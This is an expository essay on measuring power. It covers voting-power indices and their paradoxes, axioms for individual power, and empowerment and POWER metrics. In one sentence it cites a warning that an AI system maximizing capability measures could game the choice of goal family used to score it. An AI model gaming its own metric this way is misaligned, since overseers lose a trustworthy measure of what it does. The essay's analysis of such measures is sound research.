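In 1995 Felsenthal and Machover blamed the index for some failures but not for others. Machover explains the policy behind this in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*. People should correct their intuition if analysis can show why a surprising result is reasonable, but the index is suspect if nobody can find an explanation.

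Luxembourg gained power in 1973 because the enlargement created votes that it could decide. But Felsenthal and Machover found no explanation for why, on the normalized Banzhaf index, a member can lose power by taking over a colleague's votes. They rejected that index and concluded that Shapley–Shubik was the only reasonable one, because it alone avoided all the serious paradoxes known at the time.

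In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount that they changed their minds three years later. Working with William Zwicker, they had shown that a second chamber can cause problems for the Shapley–Shubik index. They had also found the missing explanation for the normalized Banzhaf index: they had mistaken a smaller share of the total for a loss of influence.

### Influence and shares of a prize

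Felsenthal and Machover now distinguish I-power from P-power. I-power is influence, meaning a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves.

A council's vote on whether to build a bridge is a case of influence. Members vote on the merits, the bridge affects everyone however they voted, and the ballot could be secret. The division of ministries among parties is closer to a case of shares. The parties bargain, make binding agreements and leave the losers with nothing, so everyone has to know who voted for what.

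The absolute Banzhaf measure suits influence because it is the probability that a voter decides the result, given no information about how the others will vote. The Shapley–Shubik index suits shares because it comes from the Shapley value, a formula in game theory for dividing what a group of players can gain by cooperating. The difference shows up in a committee of seven equal members, which Machover uses as an example:

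| Score of each member | Majority rule | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| Chance of being decisive, if the proposal passes | 0.313 | 1 |
| Chance of being decisive, if the proposal fails | 0.313 | 0.008 |
| Normalized Banzhaf | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.143 | 0.143 |

One seventh is the right value for each member's share under either rule, because the prize is fixed and the members are interchangeable. But it describes influence poorly, because under majority rule a member can decide the result in 20 of the 64 ways the other six might vote, while under unanimity a member can do so in only one.

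The second and third rows show the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, two measures that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971. They explain why someone who mostly wants to block proposals might prefer unanimity, even though it gives each member less influence overall. Normalizing either measure gives 1/7 under both rules, so the normalized values don't show this difference between the rules.

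The distinction also matters to the test for members who share a veto. Requiring ten such members to each have at least a tenth of a dictator's power makes sense for shares, which must add up to a fixed total. Influence has no fixed total, so failing the test counts less against the absolute Banzhaf measure.

### Why influence doesn't add up

Unlike shares of a prize, members' chances of deciding a vote don't have to sum to 1, because several members can be decisive in the same vote. In a five-member majority vote, each member is decisive with probability 3/8, so the five scores sum to 1.875.

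Adding up voters' scores can give bad advice. Suppose three of the five voters agree to settle their position by majority among themselves and then vote together. The bloc controls every result, so its score is 1, less than its members' previous total of 1.125. Each member now decides the bloc's position, and with it the result, half the time, up from 3/8, so all three have gained power even though the paradox of size would suggest a loss. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) prove in *Annexations and Alliances* that joining a bloc can benefit every member even when the bloc's score is below their previous total, and can fail to do so when it is above.

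The same error affected a dispute about the European Union. Garrett and Tsebelis, who opposed using power indices there, pointed out that if Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal voted as a bloc in the Council of Ministers, their combined normalized Banzhaf score would fall from about 0.32 to 0.25. They asked why these governments would choose to lose power. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that the bloc's absolute score would be 0.355, while the four countries' separate absolute scores add up to 0.325. They add that even this comparison may mean little, since adding the separate scores doesn't measure the countries' joint influence.

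### How the two concepts became confused

Lionel Penrose, who worked mainly in genetics and psychiatry, published a measure of influence in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. Other researchers largely forgot it. When Shapley and Shubik published their index in 1954, readers credited them with founding the field and saw it as a branch of game theory. Shapley wrote that in voting "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

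John Banzhaf, a lawyer concerned with equal representation, rejected the Shapley–Shubik index in 1965 because it treated legislators as players trying to maximize their winnings. In later papers, however, he described that index and his own as essentially similar. His followers then normalized the Banzhaf scores to add up to 1, like Shapley–Shubik scores. Coleman objected that the usual question is whether a group will act, not how the winners will divide the gains, but most theorists ignored this objection.

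The confusion also produced a new index. In 1978 Michael Laver complained that the Banzhaf count gives a full point to every member who could bring down a coalition, however many others could do the same. His objection would apply to a rule for dividing a prize, but not to a count of how often each member is decisive. R. J. Johnston, who had used the Banzhaf index, responded with a compromise index that splits the point equally among those members. Felsenthal and Machover say that this index has no coherent justification. In 1980 Brian Barry called the Banzhaf index "a mere gimmick" and proposed a replacement, which turned out to be half the absolute Banzhaf measure.

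The two concepts don't divide the indices perfectly, because Shapley–Shubik also measures influence if voters share an unknown probability of voting yes. Felsenthal and Machover accept this derivation but object that it makes voters behave like clones, whereas a measure of the rules alone should assume nothing about how similar voters are.

### The search for an index of shares

Separating the concepts saved the absolute Banzhaf measure but left no satisfactory index of shares. Felsenthal and Machover consider Shapley–Shubik the best candidate but doubt that anyone can make the concept of power as a share precise. No one has convincingly explained how bargaining among more than two players would produce Shapley–Shubik's shares. Shapley and Shubik called the random order in which players join "just a convenient conceptual device".

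Felsenthal (2016), in *A Well-Behaved Index of a Priori P-Power for Simple N-Person Games*, argues that every earlier index of shares violates at least one compelling postulate, and proposes a new index that satisfies them all. It assumes that only the winning coalitions with the fewest members form, that these coalitions are equally likely, and that the members of each split the prize equally.

In the assembly [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the two largest members form the only winning coalition of two. Felsenthal's index therefore gives them 1/2 each and the others nothing, although each member with 15 votes can decide some results. This allocation respects dominance, but it is plausible only if larger coalitions never form. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025) extend the index to assemblies whose members have already formed groups, in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with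 a priori unions for decision-making processes*.

### Is monotonicity compulsory?

In that assembly, the Public Good Index gives the member with 20 votes less power than a member with 15. This violates local monotonicity, the rule that more votes never mean less power. Felsenthal and Machover call any such violation "pathological", but Manfred Holler, who devised the index, thinks the violation can be informative.

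Holler and Napel (2003), in *Local Monotonicity of Power*, argue that a measure can help people design a voting system in which power rises with votes only if it can show when power fails to do so. A member who learns that they are at a disadvantage could also try to form a bloc. Holler and Nurmi (2014), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, add that these failures point to features of a decision that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can't show.

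Holler and Napel also ask why anyone who insists on monotonicity doesn't simply measure power by number of votes, which always satisfies it. The requirement is meant to rule out bad measures, not to identify the best one. The absolute Banzhaf measure also satisfies it but, unlike a vote count, can assign a member with 5 votes as much power as one with 47.

Their better argument is that real votes depend on more than weights and a quota. Holler and Napel point out that a centrist party can be pivotal more often than a somewhat larger party at one extreme. In Laruelle and Valenciano's example, a large right-wing party has 2 votes, three small left-wing parties have 1 each, and a proposal needs 3. If the small parties always vote together against the large one, they win every time. Each small party could change any result by switching sides, but the large party never could, although it has the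 most votes.

This shows that actual influence doesn't always rise with votes, but it doesn't justify the Public Good Index, which uses no information about which parties agree. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that decisiveness always respects dominance if the probability of each combination of votes depends only on how many members vote yes. Monotonicity is therefore a reasonable requirement for a measure of influence that treats voters as interchangeable, but not for one that takes their alliances and opinions into account.

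The Public Good Index needs a different defence. Holler argues that a coalition produces a good that all its members can enjoy in full, and that only minimal winning coalitions count because any larger coalition wins partly by luck. Machover replies that if members lose nothing by sharing the good, nobody has a reason to exclude extra members. It is also unclear which minimal coalition should get the credit when a larger one wins. In [4; 3, 2, 1, 1], if the first three members vote yes, the first could have won with either of the other two.

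Kurz, in *Which Criteria Qualify Power Indices for Applications?*, partly sides with Holler but has seen no convincing explanation of what violations of local monotonicity indicate. One compromise is to mix the Public Good Index with the normalized Banzhaf index. In *The cost of getting local monotonicity*, Freixas and Kurz (2016) looked for the smallest Banzhaf share that restores monotonicity. That share is 5/11 in the assembly with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes. The mixture no longer ranks a member below one with fewer votes, but this doesn't explain what the mixture measures.

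### Getting one's way and making the difference

Laruelle and Valenciano have a broader doubt about the tests. They distinguish success, the probability that the result matches a member's vote, from decisiveness, the probability that it matches and would have been different if the member had voted the other way. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, the two have a simple relationship:

success = 1/2 + decisiveness/2

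Before 1973 Luxembourg had a decisiveness of 0 but, on this assumption, a success of 1/2. POWER likewise assigns 1/2 to a voter who can't affect the result.

When votes are not independent, success and decisiveness can move in opposite directions. In the earlier three-person example, when member 2 starts copying member 1, member 1's decisiveness falls from 3/4 to 1/4 while member 1's success rises from 7/8 to 1.

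Laruelle and Valenciano put success and decisiveness through the standard tests, and success did about as well. Both satisfy the transfer and bloc postulates however people vote, and the same condition on the votes ensures that both satisfy dominance. Decisiveness did better only on the second-chamber test, which it passes whenever the two chambers vote independently. To pass, success also needs the members of each chamber to be equally likely to vote yes. Most of the tests therefore don't distinguish a measure of power from a measure of how often people get what they want. Laruelle and Valenciano call it "very dubious" to impose postulates on a measure before specifying what it should measure.

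The tests still rule out some indices, such as Deegan–Packel. It is also easy to add a test that the success measure fails, such as requiring a measure to give 0 to a member who never affects the result. But we would add that test because power means making a difference, and that definition already settles what to measure.

### Formula, requirement or concept

When a measure fails a requirement, the fault may lie in the formula, the requirement, or the assumption that both concern the same concept. Tracing what changed the score can help identify which. If removing a single step from the calculation removes the failure, as with normalization, that step probably caused it. The recursive formula for individual power has a similar fault when it counts a town once for every route that leads there.

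If the change in the score reflects a real change in what the agent can do, the requirement is too strong. Luxembourg, for example, could decide more votes after 1973. Likewise, people who can't ignore extra options may become less able to get what they want as the menu grows, so option monotonicity shouldn't apply to them without qualification.

If the requirement is right for one purpose and wrong for another, the concept needs to be split. Under unanimity, assigning each of seven voters a seventh is correct for dividing a prize but not for measuring influence. Similarly, Sen's menu of wonderful options and his menu of dismal ones offer equal control over the outcome but very unequal prospects.

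This last response is open to abuse, since a defender could invent a new concept for any formula that fails. Machover guards against this by requiring that the concept make sense on its own, before anyone looks at the formula, and that the formula then behave as the concept implies. Empowerment meets this standard as a measure of how much an agent can communicate through the results of its actions, but not as a measure of what a traveller can achieve, because the traveller's best chance of reaching a town can rise from 5 to 35 percent without changing the score.

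## Whether the requirements can be met together

Sometimes a measure fails a requirement only because no measure could satisfy it alongside the others. Heitzig and Potham provide the strongest evidence that a large set of requirements can be met together. They list seven axioms and argue that individual power is the only measure that satisfies them all, up to the exponent ζ and the choice of unit. The argument works if the axioms are read as conditions on lists of numbers, but the axioms contradict one another when applied word for word to Heitzig and Potham's own definition of capability.

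### The seven axioms

Heitzig and Potham start with a person's capability for each listed goal and ask how to combine these numbers into one score.

- Neutrality: the score depends only on how many goals have each level of capability.
- Strict increase: the score changes continuously, and it rises if one capability rises and the others stay the same.
- Independence: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, its level doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
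- Unreachable goals: adding a goal with a capability of 0 changes nothing.
- Reliability preference: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score.
- Delay invariance: multiplying every capability in two situations by the same factor between 0 and 1 doesn't change which ranks higher.
- Additivity: if two situations don't affect each other, and each goal in the combined situation is a pair of goals, one from each, the combined score is the sum of the two scores.

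For example, a light switch in the hall gives someone 1 bit of power, and so does another in the kitchen. Together they allow four combinations, so the combined score should be 2 bits.

### From the axioms to the formula

Write a situation as a list of capabilities x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, with at least one above 0. By independence, each goal contributes to the ranking separately from the others. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu turns this into a sum:

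Power = F( f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) )

The functions f and F are continuous and strictly increasing, and neutrality makes f the same for every goal. An unreachable goal adds nothing, so f(0) = 0 and the same two functions work for lists of any length.

Now take capability δ from a goal at level x and give it to a goal at a higher level x′. Reliability preference requires a net gain:

f(x′ + δ) − f(x′) > f(x) − f(x − δ)

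An extra unit of capability is therefore worth more when the goal is already more attainable, which makes f convex (it curves upward).

Delay invariance determines the shape of the curve. Multiplying every capability by γ must keep all the totals in the same order. This is possible only if it multiplies every goal's contribution by the same number, so f(γx) = k × f(x), where k depends on γ alone. Setting x = 1 shows that k = f(γ)/f(1), which gives

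f(γx) × f(1) = f(γ) × f(x)

The only continuous increasing functions that satisfy delay invariance are powers, f(x) = αx^ζ, and convexity requires ζ > 1. If capabilities could never be 0, delay invariance would also allow logarithms and negative powers, which are undefined at 0.

Finally, suppose that the capability for a pair of goals is the product of the two separate capabilities. The total for the combined situation is then the product of the two totals, because

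sum over pairs of (x × y)^ζ = (sum of x^ζ) × (sum of y^ζ)

The scores must add when the totals multiply, so F is a logarithm. Using bits as the unit gives the formula for individual power.

### When capabilities don't multiply

The last step works for plain probabilities if a goal stays attained once reached, but it fails with discounting. Suppose someone makes two independent one-step choices, each between two sure outcomes, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. If we leave out the starting state, each choice alone gives 0.70 bits, for a sum of 1.39. Together the choices offer four sure outcomes one step away, which gives 1.70 bits. The sum is lower because it applies the discount for a single step of waiting twice.

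Heitzig and Potham also require the present state to attain some goal, which makes the mismatch a contradiction. Suppose first that a traveller has only one listed goal and has already attained it. Combining two such situations gives one pair of goals, also attained, so the combined list is the same as the original. By additivity, its score must equal twice itself, so the score is 0.

Suppose a traveller is on a train that will reach town A at the next step, and the goals "be on the train" and "be in A" have capabilities 1 and γ. The traveller's luggage is on an independent train that arrives at the same moment. Only two of the four pairs of goals are attainable: traveller and luggage both on the way, with capability 1, and both arrived, with capability γ. Dropping the unreachable pairs gives the same list as for one train, so the score of this list must be 0 too. But the list with two attainable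 goals has to score higher than the list with one.

Delay invariance never applies, because a person always has a capability of 1 for some goal, and 1 can't be γ times another capability.

Both problems disappear if the axioms apply to lists of numbers, as they do in the proof. A delay then multiplies every number in a list by γ, and combining two situations multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Individual power then satisfies all seven axioms, and only ζ and the unit remain to be chosen when combining the capabilities.

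### What each axiom rules out

Dropping an axiom shows what it contributes. The table uses the reading in terms of lists.

| Axiom dropped | What becomes possible | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | nothing new | the other axioms already imply it |
| Strict increase | −log₂ of the sum of the square roots of capabilities | power falls as capabilities rise |
| Independence | individual power at ζ = 2 plus individual power at ζ = 3 | one goal's level can affect how the others compare |
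| Unreachable goals | log₂ of the average of capability^ζ | each unreachable goal on the list lowers power |
| Reliability preference | any ζ above 0 | spreading capability can be neutral or better |
| Delay invariance | nothing new | it follows from additivity |
| Additivity | the sum of capability^ζ, without the logarithm | the ranking stays the same |

Reliability preference makes neutrality redundant. Suppose one goal counts double, with capabilities of 0.5 for that goal and 0.6 for the other. At ζ = 2, the weighted total is 2 × 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.86. Moving 0.1 of capability from the first goal to the more attainable one lowers the total to 2 × 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.81, which violates reliability preference. Weighting goals by their estimated probability, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, therefore gives up both neutrality and reliability preference.

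Delay invariance is redundant because it follows from additivity. Multiplying a list by γ is the same as combining it with a situation that has a single goal of capability γ, and by additivity this changes every score by the same amount.

The measure in the table violates independence. It scores one goal at 0.78 above three goals at 0.5 if a further goal is unreachable in both situations, and below them if that further goal is certain in both. Requiring independence rules out such reversals, but it also prevents a measure from taking into account that two goals are nearly the same. When every option is certain and counts as a separate goal, individual power ranks menus by the number of options, as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does, so it is open to the same objection about red and blue cars.

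Requiring additivity does not constrain the ranking further if delay invariance is already required. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham used the same logarithm as a design choice and called it "somewhat arbitrary" because combining several people's scores transforms them again.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem fixes the form of the measure, but a modeller still has to choose ζ, the discount factor, the goal family and the model of how the person behaves. Each choice can reverse a ranking. For instance, if only the targets count as goals, six targets that can each be reached with probability 1/2 rank above two that can be reached with certainty when ζ is below about 1.58, and rank below them when ζ is higher. A long menu can rank above or below a short one, depending on the kind of mistakes people make.

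The definition of capability is also less settled than it looks. Heitzig and Potham's six axioms for capability allow any rule of the form

C(now) = F( expected value of f( C(next) ) )

for a goal the person has not yet attained. The functions F and f are again continuous and increasing, but they are separate from the two in the proof. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest version, which makes capability a discounted probability.

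The axioms also permit a modeller to set f(x) = x² and F(y) = γ√y instead. Ignoring discounting, an outcome that can be reached with probability 1/2 then has a capability of about 0.71. With ζ = 2, this capability is squared, which gives 1/2 again, so a choice between two coin tosses scores 1 bit, the same as a choice between two certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham introduced reliability preference to rank the choice between certain outcomes higher, but the axiom alone doesn't guarantee that ranking because it applies to capabilities, not probabilities.

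### Listing a goal twice

The goal family causes a problem for every formula of this kind. Suppose a score depends only on the list of capabilities, ignores unreachable goals and rises strictly with each capability. Take any goal with a capability c above 0.

1. Add a second goal with a capability of 0. The score doesn't change.
2. Raise the second goal's capability from 0 to c. The score rises.

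The final list is the same as if the modeller had listed the first goal twice. So listing an attainable goal twice always raises power, and every measure that meets these two axioms depends on how the modeller describes the goals. For example, if a person has one sure goal, listing it twice raises their individual power from 0 bits to 1.

A measure that ignores duplicate goals has to give up either neutrality or strict increase, even if unreachable goals count. Suppose a person has capabilities a and b for two goals, with b higher. Duplicating the first goal gives the list (a, a, b), and duplicating the second gives (a, b, b). If duplicates made no difference, both lists would have the same score as (a, b). But the second list comes from the first by raising one capability from a to b, so strict increase requires it to have a higher score.

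Defining goals as sets of states doesn't prevent duplicates either. "Be in town A" and "be in town A or on the Moon" are different sets, but a traveller who can't reach the Moon has the same capability for both. If the family includes every non-empty set of states, adding one state that nobody can reach gives each existing goal a duplicate. This doubles the total, so everyone's score goes up by 1 bit and the rankings stay the same. But listing extra versions of only some goals can reverse the rankings.

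A modeller could split a goal's weight among its copies, so that two versions of "red wine" count half each. This gives up neutrality, and someone must decide which goals are copies. The modeller could instead group similar goals and count only the most attainable one in each group, which gives up strict increase and requires the same decision. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system maximizing capabilities can game the choice of its goal family, so the system being measured shouldn't make that decision.

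### Which measures add up

Empowerment satisfies additivity without any such choices. *Information Spectrum Approach to Second-Order Coding Rate in Channel Coding* states the general rule that the capacity of two independent channels used together is the sum of their capacities.

The rule in that 2008 paper covers any two channels, noisy or not. *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023) extends it to any number of channels and shows that only independent inputs reach the combined capacity. The two trains that each went to the wrong town one time in ten gave 0.531 bits, so two independent pairs give 1.062 bits.

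Combining two menus multiplies their undiscounted reachability scores instead of adding them. Two menus that each score 1.8 combine into one that scores 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, because the best chance of reaching a pair of outcomes is the product of the separate chances. The logarithms of the scores therefore add.

POWER does not add up when separate situations are combined, at least if every combination of outcomes has its own independent uniform reward. A choice between two sure trains has a POWER of 2/3, but two such choices combined have a POWER of 4/5, not 4/3. Rescaling POWER can't fix this. A person who faces one certain outcome and a person who faces a coin toss they can't control both have a POWER of 1/2. If each situation is combined with a choice between two sure trains, any rescaled version of POWER that added up would have to give both combinations the same score. But their POWER differs,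 at 0.667 for the first and 0.617 for the second. POWER does add up if the reward for a combination is the sum of two separate rewards, but this is an assumption about what people want.

Heitzig and Potham require additivity only for one person at a time. With one of their parameters set to 1, their score for a group is

Group power = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−individual power)

Two people with 1 bit each have a group power of 0. If each gets a second, independent bit, their group power is 1, although the separate scores for the first and second bits still sum to 0. The formula gives extra weight to the least powerful people, and Heitzig and Potham accept the loss of additivity to achieve this.

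### The requirements side by side

The table assumes that other people don't react to the agent's options. "Conditional" means the result depends on a choice the modeller makes or on the kind of agent.

| Requirement | Empowerment | POWER | Reachability score | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option never lowers power | Pass | Conditional: old rewards must stay fixed | Pass | Conditional: can fail if people can't ignore options |
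| An option that isn't a mixture of old ones raises power | Fail: some new options add nothing | Conditional: all kinds of reward function must be possible | Fail: misses safe compromises | Conditional: a listed goal must become more attainable |
| Reliability preference | Fail: certainty can tie with coin tosses | Conditional: depends on the distribution | Fail: the sum stays the same | Pass: ζ is above 1 |
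| The agent's actual goal doesn't matter | Pass | Conditional: the distribution must ignore it | Pass | Pass |
| Guesses about likely goals don't affect the ranking | Pass: no goals | Fail: needs a distribution | Pass: counts every state | Conditional: no probabilities, but the list matters |
| Listing a goal twice changes nothing | Pass: no goals | Conditional: copies must share one probability | Pass: no separate list | Fail: copies add up |
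| Splitting or merging states keeps the ranking | Fail: controllable detail can reverse it | Conditional: rewards must depend on fixed features | Fail: counts each version | Conditional: goals must be fixed sets of states |
| The ranking is the same for every horizon | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A shared delay keeps the ranking | Fail: the horizon acts as a deadline | Pass | Pass | Conditional: waiting must not attain the goals being compared |
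| Only options the agent could find and use count | Fail: assumes the best choice | Fail: assumes the best policy | Fail: assumes the best policy | Conditional: needs an accurate behaviour model |
| Unused power counts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| More votes never mean less power | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Independent situations add up | Pass | Fail | Conditional: take the logarithm and don't discount | Conditional: no discounting, and goals must stay attained |

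The row on votes applies when the other voters decide by tossing fair coins and the two goals are for the proposal to pass and for it to fail. In that case, a voter with more votes can give the proposal any chance of passing that a voter with fewer votes can, so having more votes does not lower any of the four scores.

### Which requirement to weaken

If delay invariance is kept, giving up additivity loses the least. Without additivity, the scores can no longer be interpreted in bits, but the ranking doesn't change. Someone who only wants to know which of two situations gives a person more power doesn't need it.

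When strict requirements conflict, weakening one of them often removes the conflict. For example, if every state is a goal, no measure can satisfy reliability preference and also ignore a split that chance decides. The conflict disappears if reliability preference requires only that moving capability to the more attainable goal never lowers power, which allows ζ = 1.

Other requirements need a narrower scope. Option monotonicity is reasonable for agents that can ignore an option, and stability across horizons is reasonable only for the horizons that matter for the purpose at hand. Neither restriction requires a new formula.

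Neutrality is harder to weaken, because unequal weights reflect somebody's view of which goals matter or which are copies of others. Keeping neutrality still requires that judgement, since the modeller has to choose which goals to list. Explicit weights at least let other people see the judgement and dispute it.

The requirement for a complete ranking can also be dropped. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no complete ranking can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. The inclusion ordering avoids this problem because it leaves some pairs unranked.

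Oberman keeps all four conditions for a measure of power but uses two measures to meet them. The person's power is a collection of numbers, one for each utility function, giving the value the person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. The adviser's power is how far its messages can move the person's behaviour, and the results of that behaviour, from what would have happened without advice. Neither measure uses a distribution over goals, and both measure influence rather than luck. Only the adviser's measure has to be zero when messages have no effect, and only the person's has to let a loss of power be calculated by subtraction.

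Oberman reduces that loss to a single number by using the utility function the person had at the start, so the measure is no longer independent of the person's actual goal. In the simplest example, a person left alone would always choose a task worth 1 over one worth 0. If the person follows the adviser's messages 30 percent of the time, the guaranteed value falls to 0.7 per round, a loss of 0.3. For someone who valued the two tasks equally, the loss would be 0.
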